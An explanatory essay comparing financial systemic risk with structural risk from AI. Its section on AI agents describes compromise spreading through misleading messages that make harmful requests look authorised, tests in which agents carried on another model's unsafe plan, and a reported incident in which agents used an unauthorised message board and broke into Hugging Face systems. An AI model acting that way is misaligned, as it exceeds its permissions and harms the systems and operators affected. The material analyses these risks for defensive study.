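# Systemic risk in finance and structural risk in AI governance

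## What systemic risk and structural risk mean

Systemic risk is the risk that a whole system stops working, rather than just one part. The term comes from finance. Banks lend to one another, hold similar assets and use the same payment networks, so trouble can reach many of them at once and leave households and firms without credit. Structural risk is a newer term from the study of artificial intelligence (AI). A risk is structural when it arises because a technology changes people's incentives and environment, or because those incentives and that environment shape how people build and use the technology. Changing one actor's conduct would do little to reduce such a risk. Writers on AI policy sometimes use the two terms for the same thing, but the terms come from separate literatures that address different problems.

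### Systemic risk

Economists have never agreed on one definition of systemic risk. *What Is Systemic Risk* (Kaufman and Scott, 2003) gives one of the most cited definitions, the chance of "breakdowns in an entire system" as opposed to the failure of single parts. Kaufman and Scott say systemic risk shows when most or all of the parts move together. In banking, that would mean failures clustered in one country or several.

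They also found that authors use "systemic risk" to mean three different things. Some mean a big shock that hits most of the economy at nearly the same time, and they usually don't specify how the damage reaches each bank. Others mean a chain reaction in which Bank A fails to repay Bank B, B's loss exceeds its capital (the owners' money that absorbs losses), B then cannot repay Bank C, and so on. Only Bank A needs to have been exposed to the original shock. Still others mean a reassessment, in which one bank takes a heavy loss and depositors and lenders notice that other banks hold similar loans, so they pull their money out of those banks before anyone has worked out which ones are sound.

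The chain reaction is a case of contagion, in which failure passes from one unit to another along a link between them. The reassessment starts from common exposure, in which many units depend on the same thing, so one shock hits them all whether or not they are linked. Kaufman and Scott use "contagion" for both, which is unhelpful because the remedies differ. Limiting the loans between two banks can stop a chain reaction, but it doesn't protect two unconnected banks that both lent to the same property developers.

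Schwarcz (2008), in *Systemic Risk*, compared three definitions then in use and found little agreement. One began with any "event", another with a "modest economic shock", and the third with a default by one market participant. The consequences ranged from a string of losses to "repercussions". In his own working definition, an economic shock, such as the failure of a market or an institution, sets off either a chain of further failures or a chain of significant losses to financial institutions. Capital then becomes more expensive or scarcer, and prices in financial markets often swing widely. He included markets because companies by then raised much of their money by selling securities directly to investors, so the failure of a market could leave them short of funds much as the failure of a bank could.

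Schwarcz also distinguished systemic risk from *systematic* risk, the risk of ordinary market downturns that investors cannot avoid by diversifying. He warned regulators against suppressing these downturns because they help markets correct themselves. In *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025) credit him with a definition about successive losses "along a chain of institutions or markets", but he was quoting Kaufman and went on to replace that definition with his own.

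After the global financial crisis of 2008, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 1092/2010* (2010) set up the European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), a Frankfurt body that monitors the financial system as a whole and issues warnings and recommendations. The regulation defines systemic risk as "a risk of disruption in the financial system" that could seriously harm the real economy and the working of the EU's internal market. Since a 2019 amendment, this can mean the real economy of a single member state. The definition requires only disruption, which is less severe than breakdown. It also concerns harm to people and firms outside finance who depend on the financial system, whereas Kaufman and Scott placed the harm in the system itself.

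The ESRB's task is called macroprudential oversight, a term few people outside central banking knew before 2008. Macroprudential rules aim to keep the financial system as a whole safe, whereas microprudential rules aim to keep each institution safe. Borio (2003) explains the difference in *Towards a macroprudential framework for financial supervision and regulation*, a paper from the Bank for International Settlements (a bank for central banks), by treating a country's financial institutions as the securities in one portfolio. A microprudential supervisor looks at the worst losses on each security and ignores how they move together. A macroprudential supervisor first decides how large a loss on the whole portfolio is acceptable, then sets each institution's rules by how much it adds to that loss. Common exposures are central to the macroprudential approach because, according to VoxEU's *We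 are all macroprudentialists now*, they explain why institutions can fail together.

The two approaches also differ on where risk comes from. Microprudential rules treat it as coming from outside, but Borio argued that the financial system creates part of its own risk. In his example, a firm that faces higher risk may sensibly tighten its limits and sell assets. If every firm does so, prices fall, credit becomes scarce and each firm may end up worse off. So a supervisor cannot conclude that the system is safe because each institution looks safe. A system can also be safe without every institution surviving, since some can fail with little harm to the economy.

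Borio (2014) recalled in *Macroprudential frameworks* that the financial crisis took the word "macroprudential" from "virtual obscurity" to "rock-star status" almost overnight. He compared the older rules to a single speed limit for cars and trucks, whatever the traffic. Basel III, the international bank standards that followed the crisis, changed this by requiring more capital from banks whose failure would do the most damage and by adding a capital buffer that authorities can increase during a credit boom.

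*Artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues, 2025), a report from the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, sorts the sources of fragility in a financial system into five categories.

- Liquidity mismatch means that a bank owes money which depositors can demand today but has put it into loans that it cannot quickly turn into cash.
- Common exposure means that many institutions face the same risk, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
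- Interconnectedness means that institutions have claims on one another, in a chain or around a central hub, so that trouble at one reaches the rest.
- Lack of substitutability means that very few suppliers provide a critical service, such as card payments, so that users have nowhere else to go when one fails.
- Leverage means that institutions fund themselves largely with debt, which magnifies both booms and busts.

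These overlap. If many small banks all have claims on one large bank, they have both a link to it and a common exposure. Cecchetti and colleagues trace all five to externalities (costs that fall on people who had no part in the decision that caused them) and moral hazard (the extra risk someone takes because others will bear part of the loss). Deposit insurance, emergency central bank loans and shareholders' limited liability all mean that a bank's owners do not bear the full cost of a bad bet. The financial account of systemic risk therefore already includes incentives, which matters for the comparison with structural risk.

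### Structural risk

The idea of structural risk from AI goes back to *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019), a short article on the website Lawfare. At the time, most analysts divided the dangers of AI into misuse and accidents. Misuse covers people who use AI unethically, most clearly with malicious intent, such as by forging a video for political disruption or sending a drone to bomb a target. Accidents are harms from systems that behave in unintended ways, such as a self-driving car that misreads the road and crashes. Zwetsloot and Dafoe accepted both categories but objected that they cover only the last step before the harm, the person who misused the technology or the system that malfunctioned, when the chain of causes is often much longer. Looking only at that step leads to remedies aimed at it, such as ethical guidelines, access restrictions, punishment or better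 engineering.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe illustrate structural risk with the European railways before the First World War. On one prominent reading, the railways' interlocking schedules forced governments to mobilise their armies quickly and completely or not at all, which helped turn a crisis full of uncertainty and largely defensive decisions into a general war. Nobody misused the trains, and they worked as intended. Zwetsloot and Dafoe acknowledge that historians still dispute how much the railways mattered, so the example shows what a structural cause would look like but cannot prove that such causes are common.

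Zwetsloot and Dafoe tell the perspectives apart by asking whether the risk would have been much lower if one agent had behaved differently. With misuse, that agent is the malicious user, and stopping that person helps. With accidents, it is the engineer, who might have been more careful. In a structural case, the risk stays roughly the same. If one general staff had decided to wait in 1914, its neighbours' timetables, and the pressure they put on everyone, would not have changed. They compare this to an avalanche, where it may be more useful to ask why the slope became so steep than what set the snow moving.

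AI and the structure in which people make decisions can affect each other. Their main example of AI altering that structure is nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. If AI helped one state to track another's submarines and mobile missiles, the threatened state would have a reason to escalate early in a crisis, even if it wanted only to defend itself. AI would then have raised the odds of war, even if the war itself involved no AI system. Their examples from outside security include markets that tip towards monopoly because AI favours large firms, and the erosion of privacy as data become cheaper to collect and sell.

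Structure can also shape AI. Career and market pressures had a good deal to do with a fatal crash involving a self-driving Uber car in early 2018, though commentators at first blamed the car's vision system. Investigators later found that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the collision, but engineers had switched the emergency brake off. They feared that an oversensitive brake would make the car look worse than competitors' cars, and they felt pressure to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting the self-driving unit.

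The Uber case also shows that the test is imprecise, because the answer depends on who counts as one agent. A single engineer's refusal might have changed little, since a colleague under the same pressure could have switched off the brake instead. A different decision by Uber as a whole would have prevented this crash, though perhaps not the next one at a rival company. Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not settle the matter. *Clarifications about structural risk from AI*, a later forum post that Jess Whittlestone co-wrote, avoids part of this difficulty by treating structure as a perspective on any risk. On that reading it makes no sense to ask what share of AI risk is structural, although one can still ask how much incentives contribute to a given danger. "Structural risk" is then shorthand for a risk in which structural causes such as incentives dominate, and it can overlap with accident and misuse.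 One commenter on the post disliked even calling the Uber crash an accident, since the engineers had made a choice.

Zwetsloot and Dafoe do not discuss banking or use the term "systemic risk" in their 2019 article. They took "structure" from the social sciences, where it is contrasted with "agency", and drew most of their examples from international security. Anyone who treats systemic risk and structural risk as the same concept therefore needs to justify doing so.

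### Three ideas from complex systems

The term "tight coupling", from the study of complex systems, applies to both concepts. It means that parts depend on one another with so little slack that a disturbance in one reaches the next before anyone can step in. A train journey with four-minute connections is tightly coupled because one late arrival disrupts the rest of the trip. Kaufman and Scott quote a Bank of England governor who compared financial firms to mountaineers roped together, each liable to pull the others off the rock face. The mobilisation schedules before 1914 are an example of tight coupling in structural risk. According to Hacker and colleagues, tight coupling is what allows a minor disturbance to grow into a catastrophe.

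Feedback occurs when an effect acts back on its own cause. For example, a microphone too near its loudspeaker picks up the amplified sound, which is then amplified again and gets louder. Cecchetti and colleagues describe how leverage creates a feedback loop in finance. Rising prices make collateral worth more, which makes it easier to borrow and buy more, which pushes prices higher. In a bust, each step reverses. Two states are also in a feedback loop when each sees the other's precautions as preparation for attack, because the fear this creates leads both to take more precautions.

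A threshold is a point below which a system absorbs pressure with little visible change and beyond which it changes abruptly. Bank capital sets a threshold in the chain reaction because, as Kaufman and Scott stress, a loss passes on only if it exceeds the capital of the bank it hits. If a bank has 8 million euros of capital, a loss of 7 million leaves it weak but able to pay its debts, and the chain stops there. A loss of 9 million leaves it a million short, and the shortfall passes to its creditors. The avalanche also has a threshold, because the steepening slope holds its snow until quite a small event brings it down.

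### Where the concepts differ

What is harmed? In finance the answer is a particular system with a known job, which is to move money from savers to borrowers and to settle payments, together with the economy that relies on it. Structural risk has no such fixed object. The harms that Zwetsloot and Dafoe list fall on peace between states, competition, employment and privacy. (The EU's AI Act complicates matters by tying "systemic risk" to the capabilities of the most advanced general-purpose AI models, meaning models that can do many kinds of task and that firms build into many products.)

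Financial losses spread through contracts between institutions, through falling prices, or by hitting many institutions that hold the same assets. An examiner with enough data could in principle trace much of this on balance sheets. Structural harm spreads through decisions, when a technology changes what one actor can do and therefore what it makes sense for others to do. The macroprudential account of systemic risk comes close to this, since Borio's cautious firms also harm one another when each acts sensibly.

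Kaufman and Scott's definition of systemic risk requires something to break down, although it is hard to say what. The Atlanta Fed's *Notes from the Vault* praised the definition but objected that "breakdown" is vague. It asked whether anyone could tell with precision if the run on the British bank Northern Rock, or the falling prices of complex mortgage-linked securities, had put the financial system at risk of a breakdown in 2007 and 2008. The European Union's definition uses "disruption", which still implies an interruption of normal service. Structural risk does not require even an interruption. Markets can tip towards monopoly and privacy can erode while every machine works as its makers intended, and there may never be a day when anyone could say the system had failed.

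## How one failure spreads to others

Contagion requires a link through which one failure can spread to others. In banking, the link can be a signed loan contract or just a depositor's guess about what other depositors will do. Economists have modelled both closely, and some researchers now apply similar mathematics to AI systems that exchange messages and act on them.

### Bank runs

Diamond and Dybvig (1983), in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*, explained how a run can destroy a bank that has made no bad loans. People want access to their savings at any moment, but the most productive investments take time and pay little if ended early. Because only some depositors will need cash early, a bank can promise everyone a decent return on demand and still leave most of the money invested.

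An invented example shows the danger. A hundred people each deposit 100 euros in a bank. The bank puts the 10,000 euros into projects that double the money in two years but return only the original sum if stopped after one. It promises 110 euros to anyone who withdraws after a year. If 25 people need their money then, the bank pays out 2,750 euros and the remaining 7,250 euros grow to 14,500. The 75 who waited get about 193 euros each, so anyone who doesn't need the money early does better by waiting.

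Now suppose everyone tries to withdraw after a year. The bank owes 11,000 euros but can raise only 10,000. It serves people in the order they arrive, so the first 90 get 110 euros each, the next gets the last 100, and nine get nothing. A depositor who expects this has reason to hurry to the front of the queue, even without needing the money. Running already makes sense once 82 people withdraw, because those who wait will then get about 109 euros each, less than the 110 on offer to anyone still served in time.

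Both outcomes are equilibria, meaning that each depositor makes the best choice given what the others do. Diamond and Dybvig attribute the run to a shift in expectations that "could depend on almost anything". The run still does damage, because the bank calls in loans and stops projects that would have paid off. They contrast this with an older account from Irving Fisher, in which depositors run because the bank's assets no longer cover what it owes. The difference matters because calming depositors saves a sound bank but only delays the failure of one that has already lost the money.

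The bank could rule out runs by paying just 100 euros for early withdrawals, but then its depositors would do no better than if they had invested on their own. It could also stop paying after the 25th withdrawal. Everyone else would then know that the rest of the money would stay invested, so they would have no reason to hurry. That works well if the bank knows how many people will really need cash. When the number is uncertain, Diamond and Dybvig found that government deposit insurance can do better, because insured depositors gain nothing by withdrawing before others.

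Lenders without insurance can still withdraw their money in a run. An article from the University of Chicago's Booth School of Business quotes Ben Bernanke, who headed the US central bank during the 2008 crisis. He said in 2009 that insurance and similar guarantees had made runs by ordinary depositors largely obsolete. But he said September and October 2008 had shown some features of a classic panic, in which short-term lenders run on a whole set of institutions.

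A run can also spread to banks that owe the first one nothing, through the kind of reassessment Kaufman and Scott described. According to Cecchetti and colleagues, smartphones and social networks have made this more dangerous because depositors can now withdraw their money faster.

### Default along a chain of debts

In *Financial Contagion*, Allen and Gale (2000) argued that theories of self-fulfilling panic can fit almost any pattern of events because they rest on expectations alone. If regions have no real connection, such a theory is equally consistent with a crisis that spreads and one that does not. Allen and Gale wanted to identify conditions under which contagion had to occur, so they needed real links between banks.

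One firm's failure spreads to others most directly through debt. *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (Eisenberg and Noe, 2001) works out how much each firm pays when many firms owe one another money and some cannot pay in full. The online textbook chapter *Clearing Payment Vector* lists the method's three rules. No firm pays more than it has, shareholders get nothing until the firm has paid all its creditors, and a firm that cannot pay in full pays its creditors in proportion to what it owes them.

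Suppose A owes B 100 and B owes C 100. A has only 60, and B has 20 of its own. A pays B the 60, and B then pays C all 80 it has, so C loses 20. B's own funds absorbed half of A's shortfall of 40. C would have lost nothing if B had had 40 of its own, and the full 40 if B had had none.

This chain is easy to settle because A's payment doesn't depend on any other bank's. Debts between banks can also run in circles. If C owes A 30, then A's payment depends on C's, which depends on B's, which depends on A's. The solution is a set of payments that are consistent with one another. A has 60 of its own plus 30 from C, so it pays B 90. B has 20 of its own plus the 90 from A, so it pays C the full 100 and keeps 10. C pays A the full 30. Eisenberg and Noe proved that such a set of payments always exists, that under mild conditions there is only one, and that an efficient procedure can find it.

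In the first example, A falls 40 short and B and C lose 20 each, so the total loss does not grow as it spreads. Contagion does more damage when failure itself wastes money. If the 20 that B holds is a long-term loan that would fetch only 10 in a quick sale, C receives 70 and loses 30. Together B and C lose 50, although A's shortfall is still 40. *Contagion in Financial Networks* (2011) notes that trouble on the asset side of banks' balance sheets can reinforce contagion through debts, particularly when key assets are hard to sell.

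### When more links help and when they hurt

Banks have good reasons to lend to one another. Allen and Gale model four regions where, at any time, some have many depositors who need cash and others have few. Banks hold deposits in one another's regions and withdraw them when local demand is high. This moves existing cash between regions, so it insures them all only if the system as a whole has enough. If total demand exceeds the supply, every bank calls in its deposits elsewhere to avoid selling long-term investments at a loss. These claims cancel out, and the region in trouble gets nothing.

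What happens next depends on who holds claims on whom. If each region has claims on all the others, the troubled region can draw on the other three. Each sells a little, and there may be no crisis. If each region has a claim only on its neighbour, the neighbour takes the whole shock and may fail, which exposes the next one. Banks further along could have helped, but they have no reason to sell anything until the crisis reaches them. Having very few links can also stop contagion. If the four regions form two separate pairs, a crisis in one pair cannot spread to the other.

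*Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi, 2015) showed that which network best limits contagion depends on the size of the shock. The paper compared a ring, in which each bank borrows from one other bank, with a complete network, in which each bank borrows equally from all the others. For small shocks, the complete network has the fewest contagious defaults and the ring has the most. For large shocks, the complete network loses its advantage, and networks made up of groups of banks with few claims on other groups are much more stable.

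A simplified example with five banks shows how spreading debts among more lenders can contain a small loss but not a large one. Each bank has 15 of its own funds, and one fails with 40 of its debts to other banks unpaid. In a ring, where each bank borrows from only one other, the first lender loses 40 and fails, the second loses 25 and fails, and the third loses 10 and survives. In a complete network, where each bank borrows equally from all the others, four lenders lose 10 each and all survive. If the unpaid debt is 100 instead, each lender in the complete network loses 25, and all four fail. All four also fail in the ring, one after another. But if the first bank had borrowed from only one other, and that bank owed nothing to the remaining three, those three would lose nothing.

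In that last case, the remaining 85 falls on the second bank's outside creditors, such as its depositors. Acemoglu and colleagues describe the same trade-off in their model, where weak links protect the rest of the system by leaving more of the loss with the distressed banks' outside creditors. A network with few bank failures may therefore still be bad for savers.

These results are relevant to a rule in the US Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 that limits how much one firm may have at stake with any single counterparty. The limit pushes banks to spread their lending more widely, which on this model should help with small shocks but give less protection against a very large one.

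Acemoglu and colleagues saw their result as support for a 2009 conjecture by Andrew Haldane of the Bank of England that dense financial networks may be "robust-yet-fragile". Haldane developed the idea with the ecologist Robert May in *Systemic risk in banking ecosystems* (2011), which compares banking networks with food webs. May had shown in the 1970s that, in simple mathematical models, adding species and links can make an ecosystem less stable. Haldane and May considered a modular structure, with many links inside each group and few between groups, as a way to contain damage in finance. The comparison is useful for thinking about a network's shape, but it cannot show how a particular financial loss spreads, because that depends partly on how bankruptcy law divides the loss among creditors, and food webs have no equivalent.

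How far a failure spreads depends as much on what passes along the links as on how many links there are. Acemoglu and colleagues point to related work on firms that supply one another with goods, where under certain assumptions the density of the network doesn't affect how far shocks spread. In a network of debts, by contrast, a bank's own funds can stop a loss completely. So anyone applying a result about bank networks to AI first needs to ask whether AI failures spread the way losses on debts do.

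### A contagion model for AI agents

An AI agent takes actions, such as running code or sending messages, as well as producing text for a person to read. Agents can use one another as tools, work on shared files and negotiate on behalf of different people. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability* (Nagaraj and Lee, 2026), a preliminary monograph by two Federal Reserve economists writing in their own names, models what happens when a failure passes between agents. Its parameters are illustrative, so its results describe the model's behavior and are not measurements of any existing group of agents.

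The model of contagion comes from the mathematics of epidemics. One agent becomes compromised, perhaps because an attacker exploits a flaw. Each of its links to other agents then has a fixed probability of passing the compromise on. The branching ratio, β, is the average number of links per agent multiplied by that probability. If an agent has ten links on average and each has a 15% chance of passing the compromise on, β is 1.5.

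How far an outbreak spreads depends on β, the average number of other agents that each compromised agent compromises. If β is below 1, the outbreak dies out after a few agents, however many there are in total. If β is above 1, it can reach a large share of them. Nagaraj and Lee calculate this share, S, from the equation S = 1 − e^(−βS).

The equation comes from the chance that an agent escapes. If the outbreak reaches a share S of all agents, an average agent has βS links that would compromise it. If links are placed at random, the chance of having no such link is e^(−βS), which must equal the share that escapes, 1 − S. For β = 1.5, S is about 58%. S rises steeply just past the threshold, from zero at β = 1 to about 18% at β = 1.1 and 80% at β = 2.

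With β at 1.5, a compromise that starts at a random agent has a 58% chance of growing into an outbreak of this size; otherwise it dies out. The average damage over many such starts is therefore about 34% of the agents. Nagaraj and Lee use the outbreak size rather than this average because a designer needs to know how bad an outbreak gets when it occurs.

Dividing the agents into four equal, isolated segments, with β still at 1.5 inside each, limits an outbreak to 58% of one segment, or about 15% of all agents. This assumes that agents keep as many links as before, all inside their own segment. If the operator instead cut the links between segments without replacing them, about three-quarters of all links would go, β would fall to about 0.4 and no large outbreak could occur. Running agents on different models also lowers β, because an attack that works on one model often fails on another.

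The 15% cap holds only when a failure starts in one place. An attacker who compromises an agent in each of the four segments can bring the spread back up to 58%. The cap therefore protects better against accidents, which tend to begin in one place, than against deliberate attacks. All these results describe very large groups, and Nagaraj and Lee offer them as rules of thumb for finite ones.

When a bank defaults, its creditors share a fixed loss, so four lenders each lose less than one would, but a malicious instruction can reach four agents in full as easily as one. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, more links therefore only raise β, and the protective effect that Allen and Gale found in complete networks has no counterpart. Links between agents can still be worth having for the work they make possible. *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) mentions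 earlier research in which defences against spreading instructions also made agents worse at working together. Cutting a link between banks has a similar drawback, since it removes the insurance that the link provided.

Nagaraj and Lee also consider how failure can spread without a technical flaw. A compromised agent can send another agent a message that makes a harmful request look authorised, and the second agent carries it out with its own legitimate permissions. These messages form a second set of links between agents, with its own branching ratio. If the technical ratio is 0.8 and the message ratio is 0.4, neither could sustain an outbreak alone, but their combined ratio of 1.2 is enough for one to reach about 31% of the agents.

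That sum is valid only if an agent that acts on a misleading message also becomes a source of the technical compromise. If such an agent can only pass on the message, the larger of the two ratios determines whether the outbreak grows, and at 0.8 it dies out. Nagaraj and Lee think the assumption usually holds where agents share a workspace, because the harmful act is often to write something that other agents will read. If the ratio for messages exceeds 1 by itself, dividing the technical network into segments no longer caps the outbreak, and operators would also have to restrict which agents can send messages to which.

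That may be feasible inside one company. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) deals with agents that work across several organisations, where an error or compromise in one organisation's agent can spread into another's network along a path the second organisation can neither see nor control. Eisenberg and Noe could assume a full list of who owes what to whom, but no such list exists for agents that meet on the open internet, so an operator may not know its own β.

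### Evidence of spread among AI agents

Researchers have measured parts of this process, mostly in simulations and controlled tests. *Agent Smith*, an experiment that Wu and colleagues describe, placed an adversarial image in one simulated agent's memory and found that it spread to others as they interacted in pairs. Research on "prompt infection" tested a similar attack using text that causes each agent to copy it into its own messages. Both show that an attack designed to spread can do so, but they provide less evidence about whether an unsafe plan would spread if nobody had designed it to.

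Wu and colleagues, at a security laboratory of the Chinese technology company Tencent, came closer to addressing that question. They built 20 test scenarios in which an agent could carry out a prohibited action. On normal tasks, agents in the four model set-ups did so in 0 to 5% of cases. When the researchers gave the agents a record of work in which another model had already begun the unsafe plan, and told them to continue, the rate rose to between 40 and 95%.

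The test did not measure the chance that one agent passes a failure to another. It gave agents an unsafe plan as unfinished work, which may influence them more than a message from a stranger would, and nobody checked whether they passed it on. If these rates were chances of transmission, they would be alarming, because β would reach 1 with an average of just over one link per agent at 95%, or two and a half at 40%. Some agents would also have done the same harm if simply asked. The rates after exposure were 5 to 45 percentage points higher than the rates for a direct harmful request, and this difference is the better measure of what inherited work adds.

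Wu and colleagues also looked for unintended links. In one widely available set-up for testing coding agents, two supposedly separate environments shared a network by default, and the researchers passed fresh data from one to the other. Switching off the receiving environment's network access stopped this. Another tool, which gave each environment its own network, blocked the transfer from the start. The researchers conclude that they tested two ingredients of contagion, a path and a susceptible recipient, and did not observe a self-sustaining outbreak.

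Some evidence points the other way. Nagaraj and Lee report a 2025 study by Hansen and Lee that repeated a classic experiment on herding, in which traders see others' choices and may ignore their own information to follow them. Language models relied on their own information 61 to 97% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% for the finance professionals in the original experiment. The models followed the crowd against their own evidence, known as an information cascade, in at most 9% of decisions, compared with about 20% for the professionals. However, when the researchers told the models to maximise profit, the models began to follow the crowd when doing so was profitable. An operator's instructions can therefore change how readily behaviour spreads, and a test on an unmodified model may underestimate that spread.

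In July 2026, AI agents run by OpenAI broke into systems at Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. A large number of agents had exchanged information on a message board they were not authorised to use, and many took part in the intrusion. At first sight this looks like contagion, in which one agent finds a shortcut and posts it, and others take it up.

But the agents might have done much the same without the board. Agents built on the same or similar models and given similar tasks may reach the same idea independently, which would make this a case of common exposure. Wu and colleagues raise this problem about how the agents came to use the same board. The agents may have shared its location through a hidden channel, received common inputs or found it independently, and their convergence on it doesn't show which. Nagaraj and Lee make a similar statistical point, that totals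 for a whole group cannot separate contagion from a hidden common cause. They also model a shock that hits every agent on a shared model at once.

Contagion would be the better explanation if agents turned to the intrusion only after reading about it, whereas a shared model would be if agents with no access to the board attempted the same thing at the same rate. Nagaraj and Lee recommend deliberately varying which agents can contact each other, so that researchers can compare otherwise similar groups. The board clearly carried information between agents, but nobody has yet shown how much of the unsafe conduct it caused. Both explanations may be partly right, since a plan spreads more easily among agents that all respond to it in the same way.

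### Harm that begins without a failure

The clearing model and the epidemic model both start with a failure in one place, but many of Zwetsloot and Dafoe's structural cases do not. In their submarine example, the threatened state has a reason to escalate early even if the two states' systems are not connected, so segmentation would not remove that reason. Less contact between the two governments might even increase the danger, because each would have to guess more about the other's intentions.

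Diamond and Dybvig's bank run is the part of contagion theory closest to these cases. The bank is sound when the run begins, and each depositor acts sensibly given what the others are doing. The run also meets Zwetsloot and Dafoe's test, since it would have happened even if one of the hundred depositors had stayed at home. Deposit insurance works by changing depositors' incentives, which is the kind of remedy that a structural risk calls for. However, a run ends with a bank that cannot pay, while a market can tip towards monopoly without anything failing, so a contagion model would register no contagion in that market.

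## How shared dependence makes failures happen together

Units with a common exposure can fail together even if they aren't linked to each other, whereas contagion requires links. Such links often exist anyway, because a bank that lent to a frail firm may itself owe money to other banks. Cecchetti and colleagues say a financial system with a common exposure is like a biological system that lacks diversity, which a single change in chemistry or climate can destroy.

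### Mortgages, ratings and banks that diversify alike

Before 2008, banks pooled large numbers of mortgages and sold claims on the pools in layers. The bottom layer absorbed the first defaults, and the top layer lost money only if a great many borrowers stopped paying. The safety of the top layer therefore depended on how likely borrowers were to default together. Suppose a pool contains two mortgages, each with a 10% chance of default, and its top layer loses money only if both default. If the defaults are independent, the top layer loses money 1% of the time. If both borrowers default when local house prices fall, and only then, it loses money 10% of the time, although neither mortgage is individually riskier.

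Rating agencies gave many top layers AAA, their highest grade. For a time, markets and regulators treated all AAA securities as low-risk, according to a 2025 essay for the Systemic Risk Centre by Michael Hsu, who ran the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (a bank regulator) until early that year. These securities included company bonds, top layers of sound mortgage pools, and top layers of pools assembled from the middle layers of other pools. The last kind was safe only if defaults didn't rise in many pools at once, so a nationwide fall in house prices threatened it far more than it did a company bond. Hsu thinks that putting such different risks in one category sped up the build-up of systemic risk and hid it. An investor with dozens of AAA securities might be exposed to much the same risk in all of them.

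A standard credit model, which Vasicek (2002) and Gordy (2003) worked out for large portfolios, explains why buying more securities doesn't remove the risk they share. It assumes that each borrower's ability to repay depends on one common factor, such as the state of the economy, and on the borrower's own luck. Suppose 1% of loans default in a good year and 11% in a bad one, and one year in ten is bad. The average default rate is 2%. If a lender has only ten loans, the borrowers' individual luck strongly affects how many default in any year. With a million loans, that luck mostly averages out, and the lender can be almost certain that about 1% will default in a good year and 11% in a bad one.

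Diversification can even make joint failure more likely. Beale and co-authors (2011) found that banks that each spread their investments can become alike and fail together. In an invented example with two banks and two assets, each asset has an 8% chance of losing half its value and a 2% chance of losing all of it, independently of the other asset, and a bank fails if it loses more than 40% of its investments. If each bank buys a different asset, each fails 10% of the time and both fail 1% of the time. If each bank splits its money equally between the two assets, it survives if one asset halves and the other keeps its value, so its chance of failure drops to 4.6%. But the banks now hold the same portfolio, so the chance that both fail rises from 1% to 4.6%.

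Each bank's own supervisor would approve of the change. With these numbers, however, identical portfolios are better for the public only if a double failure does less than five times the damage of a single failure. After a single failure, the surviving bank can take over many of the failed bank's customers, which is impossible when both fail.

### A loss that more agents do not dilute

Nagaraj and Lee carry the credit model over to a fleet, their word for a population of AI agents that run on the same underlying model. They split each agent's loss into a shared part and a private part. The shared part is a loss of size M that hits every agent at once with probability p, and otherwise is zero. The private part differs from agent to agent and has an average of μ. Their measure of danger is the expected shortfall of the fleet's average loss, meaning the average over the worst cases. If those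 cases make up a fraction q of all outcomes, and p is no larger than q, then as the fleet grows the expected shortfall approaches

M × p / q + μ.

The number of agents doesn't appear in the formula. Private losses average out to μ, and the shared loss stays at full strength.

Suppose each agent has a 1% chance of losing 100, so its expected loss is 1. Expected shortfall here is the average loss across the worst 2.5% of outcomes. For a single agent it is 40. If losses are independent, it falls to about 3.9 per agent in a fleet of 100 and about 1.2 in a fleet of 10,000, and it approaches 1 as the fleet grows. If one shared fault causes all the losses, the worst 2.5% of outcomes consist of the 1% in which every agent loses 100 and another 1.5% in which nobody loses anything. The expected shortfall per agent is then 100 × 0.01 / 0.025 = 40, whatever the fleet's size. Examining agents one at a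 time would not reveal this difference, because each agent has the same 1% chance of losing 100 in both cases.

A natural response is to divide the agents among several suppliers. The table extends the example to suppliers of equal size, each with an independent 1% chance of a fault that affects all its customers.

| Suppliers | Chance of at least one fault | Chance that every agent fails | Expected shortfall per agent |
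|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1 in 100 | 40 |
| 2 | 2% | 1 in 10,000 | 40 |
| 4 | 3.9% | 1 in 100 million | 26 |
| 10 | 9.6% | negligible | 12 |

A second supplier makes total failure a hundred times rarer but leaves the expected shortfall unchanged, because faults are half as large but happen about twice as often. A second supplier therefore helps a great deal if half of a country's hospitals can cover for the other half, but much less if the damage simply adds up from one user to the next.

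Nagaraj and Lee also consider agents that react to one another's behaviour. If each agent passes on half of the average loss it sees among the others, the expected shortfall doubles. Interaction of constant strength only multiplies existing shared risk, and creates none in a large fleet. But if agents defer to one another more under stress, they all change at the same moment. Losses then cluster even if no two agents share a model, because the agents share the stressful environment.

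### The monoculture argument

In computing, the worry about common exposure is called monoculture, after the farming practice of planting a single crop, which leaves every field vulnerable to the same pest. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) argues that a shared algorithm can lower the average quality of decisions even without any shock, and even if it is more accurate than the judgement it replaces.

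They studied two firms that hire from the same applicants. Suppose there are three applicants, two able and one unsuitable, and a coin toss decides which firm hires first. A firm's own assessment ranks the unsuitable applicant first in 20% of cases, second in 20% and last in 60%. An algorithm ranks that person first in 10% of cases, second in 35% and last in 55%. With these invented figures, the algorithm is better at picking a first choice and slightly more likely to rank either able applicant above the unsuitable one.

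If both firms use the algorithm, one of them hires the unsuitable applicant in 45% of cases, because the firm that hires second takes whoever the same ranking put second. If each firm relies on its own assessment, this happens in 44% of cases. The second firm's judgement is worse than the algorithm's, but it adds information that the first firm didn't have. Kleinberg and Raghavan stress that shared algorithms don't always do harm, though they found that the conditions for harm hold in a wide range of standard models.

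Bommasani and colleagues (2022), in *Picking on the Same Person*, looked instead at who bears the errors. They use "outcome homogenization" to describe the same people getting bad results from every decision-maker, as when every firm rejects the same applicant. They hypothesized that this happens more when decision-makers share components, such as training data or a base model. In tests on standard fairness datasets, sharing training data reliably increased homogenization, and the effect was generally stronger for individuals than for groups. The results for shared base models were mixed and depended heavily on how each user adapted the model, so a common supplier doesn't always lead to common errors.

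### How often different models make the same mistake

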